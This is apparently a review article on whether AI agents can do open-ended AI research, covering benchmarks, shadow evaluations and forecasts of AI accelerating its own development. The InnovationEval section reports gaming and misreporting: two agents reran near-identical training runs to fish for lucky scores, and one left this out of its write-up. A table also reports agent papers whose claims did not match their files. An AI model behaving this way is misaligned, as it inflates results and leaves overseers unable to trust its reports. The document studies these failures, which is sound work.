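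The tasks also come with a clear score that is quick to compute and has little noise, whereas researchers at the frontier often have to build their own measure of progress. To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model couldn't access the validation data or scores and wasn't told how its work would be judged. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

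A loss of about half suggests that a good part of the models' efficiency depends on seeing the score, but with four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so we don't know how much they would have lost without it. Both models fell by a similar proportion, so the experiment gives no sign that progress between models is slower without a score, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

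TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem. *TastyBench* calls the part that TasteVal covers "tactical taste" and compares it to choosing how to climb a mountain. Models look weaker when they have to judge whole proposals, as *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found for safety research.

Other biases work against the agents. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Jaffe and Sherburn also made little effort to find the best harness for each model. An agent with an expert's budget could probably do better than 2.3, particularly if longer thinking helps.

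### What the trend does to the forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures model to see how much it would change the forecast. The model's fastest scenarios usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capabilities come sooner than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. It occurs in 51% of simulations with parameters chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators. Using the growth rate from TasteVal raises that to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

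They also tried an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep speeding up its own development. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general scale of model ability. Each point therefore adds ln 2 / 4.6, or about 0.15, to the logarithm of effective experimental compute. In a fully automated laboratory, that would be enough for AI to keep speeding up its own development for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, it would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

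Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. Both calculations assume that the multiplier grows as fast in frontier research as on eight tasks with one GPU each. A multiplier of 2 in TasteVal means reaching a score in half the time on the same hardware, which isn't the same as reaching it in the same time on half the hardware. Researchers with one GPU can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, while a large cluster runs many experiments at once. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel work is probably growing faster than the one they measured, but they have no data on it.

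The AI Futures calculation also assumes that the ability to choose good problems improves at the same rate as the ability to choose experiments. If the ability to choose problems improves more slowly, the forecast would move back towards its original dates. Kokotajlo and two other creators of the AI Futures model supported the design of TasteVal, so it fits their definition of taste well but is not an independent check on whether that definition is right.

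## What agents do when no score guides the search

Search over attempts needs a quick and trustworthy score. On MLE-bench and in code evolution, people have already framed the problem, and an agent can find out within hours whether an idea helped. Many research questions have no such score. Someone who asks how a chatbot's personality is structured must first decide what would count as an answer, and later whether the evidence is good enough. If agents succeed only by search, they should do badly on such questions because they can't rank their attempts, whereas more of their ability should carry over if they succeed by judgment.

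### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran what they call a shadow evaluation: they gave agents the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public and asked that paper's authors to grade the result. The agents can't recall the findings from training or look them up, and the reviewers know the question well because they spent months on it.

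The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One is about the structure of language models' personas and how well people can control them. The other presents a detector that warns when a tabular-data model receives inputs unlike the data it started with. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for GPUs, and full web access. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It could ask a subagent to review its paper using the conference's review form, and could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

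The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tabular data 1 out of 6. Engineering did not cause the rejections, as the agents repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and both reviewers said these resembled their own early approaches.

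The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those ideas. Each began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small hand-picked or synthetic dataset, and dropped it when the test failed. The personas agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours. After several hypotheses failed in a row, the other agent committed to a negative result 40 hours earlier than planned. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, objected that a few unsuccessful signals inside a model don't show that no useful one exists.

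A small test is a poor reason to give up an idea. Suppose a method really does raise some measure by half a standard deviation, and an agent compares ten examples with the method and ten without. At the usual 5% threshold, the test will detect the effect only about 18% of the time. An agent that tested three such methods would discard all three 54% of the time. With 64 examples in each group, the test would detect the effect about 80% of the time. (These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the runs.)

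Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The reviews listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. It is unclear whether the reviews could have served as a score, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

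The agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see their spending and had instructions to use what remained. The personas agent used just over a third, and the other used about 40%.

In these runs, the agents neither searched widely nor reasoned well about what to try. They ran many experiments but tried few research directions, although they had the money to try more. With better judgment, they would have seen that their early tests were too weak to settle anything. One possible explanation is that they worked as they would on a scored task, where it is often sensible to drop an idea that doesn't help at once because the score is fairly reliable and another attempt takes few resources. AIDE's greedy rule has much the same effect.

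### How far two cases go

Many of the collaborators thought a better model or harness might have improved the results, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using the same time and model budget. The result was similar, with nearly all the same failures. A fault specific to OpenClaw or Claude is therefore unlikely to explain them, but a harness that forces an agent to explore for longer might still help. The researchers had tried a mild version of this, a rule against writing the paper in the first 48 hours, but a subagent could waive it.

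Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Such bias could move a score by about a point, but it is a poor explanation for the rejections, because the agents' own reviewing subagent also rejected the papers. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the results, that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could influence how they do the research.

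The original authors had worked for months, and the study did not give other researchers the same question and six days to work on it. It therefore shows that the agents fell well short of a conference paper, but not how they compare with a person given the same time.

### A new method with the score left in

InnovationEval, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, separates two things that the shadow evaluations combine. The agent can measure its results, but it has to invent the method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, whose single task is to find a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The technique should beat a strong baseline by as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its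 own earlier mistakes.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Fable 5 found no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but its method slowed training. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% when they compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task. Even that part seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

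When the agents stopped making progress, both kept searching in a way that couldn't help, repeating nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out entirely. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents in the shadow evaluations misrepresented their experiments.

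Coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle, because an agent that had it could still abandon it or implement it badly. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably seen SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly reimplementing it, while Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original paper, and neither did Fable 5 when given the paper's text.

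Owen and Bye answer their title's question with "not yet", because no agent found anything comparable to SDPO and a person would have to check every claim the agents made. One task can't support a precise estimate, and the comparison sets a high standard for the agents, since SDPO worked well enough to publish and many human projects produced nothing comparable. Owen and Bye also say that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

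### Would more compute have helped?

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that computing power is not what limits such agents. They had three coding agents choose an idea, run the experiments and write a paper, three times in each of 13 areas of computer science. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference. The models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5) are now several generations old.

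Two kinds of AI reviewer graded the papers from 0 to 10. One read only the text, while the other could also inspect the code and logs. People then checked the papers for missing evidence and for claims that didn't match the files.

| Agent | Hours per paper | Score from text only | Score with code and logs | Too little evidence | Claims don't match files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13.0 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 25.6% | 31% |
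| Codex | 6.8 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 41.0% | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.1 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 82.1% | 77% |

A reviewer that saw only the text rated Claude Code's papers as good as the average human submission to the conference ICLR, which scored 5.42. But this reviewer scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, so matching the average is weak evidence of quality.

To test the effect of computing power, Zhang and colleagues repeated the eight areas that need a GPU, using Codex on the faster H100 in place of the A6000. The score with code and logs went from 4.51 to 4.26. They conclude that the limit is the agent's ability to design experiments. (The paper gives the number of H100s as one in one place and eight in another.)

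This is decent evidence that Codex couldn't turn better hardware into better papers. It is weaker evidence about what more experiments would do, because Codex planned only about six per paper, too few to need a faster GPU, and often presented its work as a pilot study. Of the three agents, the one that worked longest had the fewest papers with too little evidence, but the agents also use different models. The runs cost only about $9 per paper, so they don't show what a well-funded effort would achieve.

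A more recent test suggests that long runs don't make up for a weaker model. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions the scientists who supplied the problems had set. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19.5 hours per problem and did poorly, while Astra had the best results with a median of 1.3 hours. But Astra also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time.

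### A community of agents

Perhaps a single agent gives up too early and a large group would explore more. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues tried using a large group. Agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers.

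The largest group of studies dealt with continual learning. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of these with 166 human papers accepted by major conferences. Something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, appeared in 90% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test setup that the agents had built themselves.

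The comparison favours the humans, because peer review had already removed their weaker papers. In a fairer comparison, which matched 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months, humans led by only 0.39 points out of 10 on novelty and trailed by 2.01 on rigour. However, the judges were two Gemini models that read only the text, and Zhang and colleagues had found that kind of review unreliable. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory, which ran a structured process for replicating results.

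Using many agents didn't produce a wide search. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader and explored less. They also repeated the mistake from the shadow evaluations on a larger scale. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated this as proof that there was no effect.

The agents were much better at checking. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. In another test, an editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. The major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and the minor ones in 24 of 120. Running a criticism as code gives an agent something close to a score for whether a claim holds, but not for whether the question was worth asking.

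### Judging proposals and choosing experiments

TASTE tests whether models can tell which questions are worth asking. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt confident. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

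Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, or about 55 of 92, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would match the researchers on 46 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about five, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

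The human figure also calls for caution, since it comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues chose because people felt sure about them. Before the discussions and the selection, researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. So on ordinary proposals, experts have no consistent shared preference for a model to match.

Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE but was about level with the best human experts on TasteVal's scored problems. These results are compatible because TasteVal gives a model more chances to recover from a mistake. A model that picks a poor experiment there sees the result within an hour or two and can choose again, about twenty times in a run. On TASTE, it judges a proposal once, from a description, and never learns how the project would have turned out. A proposal's value also depends on whether the problem matters, which no validation score measures.

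TasteVal also scores models against what happened, while TASTE scores them on agreement with researchers who, like the models, haven't run the projects. *rTaste* (2026) cites earlier work in which judgments of research ideas changed after someone carried out the ideas, so a model that disagrees with the researchers isn't always wrong. *rTaste* tests proposing experiments, predicting their results and choosing among them as separate skills, and finds that agents are weaker at judging their own proposals. Organising the agents as a team didn't measurably improve their proposals on average.

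A model can pick a good direction and still propose a poor plan. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models, all written from literature up to 2025, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at their concrete approaches. Because an original idea would also fail to match, experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so the mismatch is unlikely to be explained by good ideas that the researchers missed.

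Training may improve this kind of judgment. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model to judge ideas, with citations as the training signal, and its skill carried over to later papers and to fields it hadn't seen. A second model, trained with the first as its judge, proposed ideas rated as having more potential than those of strong general models. The first model's judgments could serve as the missing score in an agent's search. But citations measure how much attention a paper gets, and an agent that optimised for them could learn to propose fashionable work.

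People at the leading laboratories still set most of the research direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site Infobae (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.
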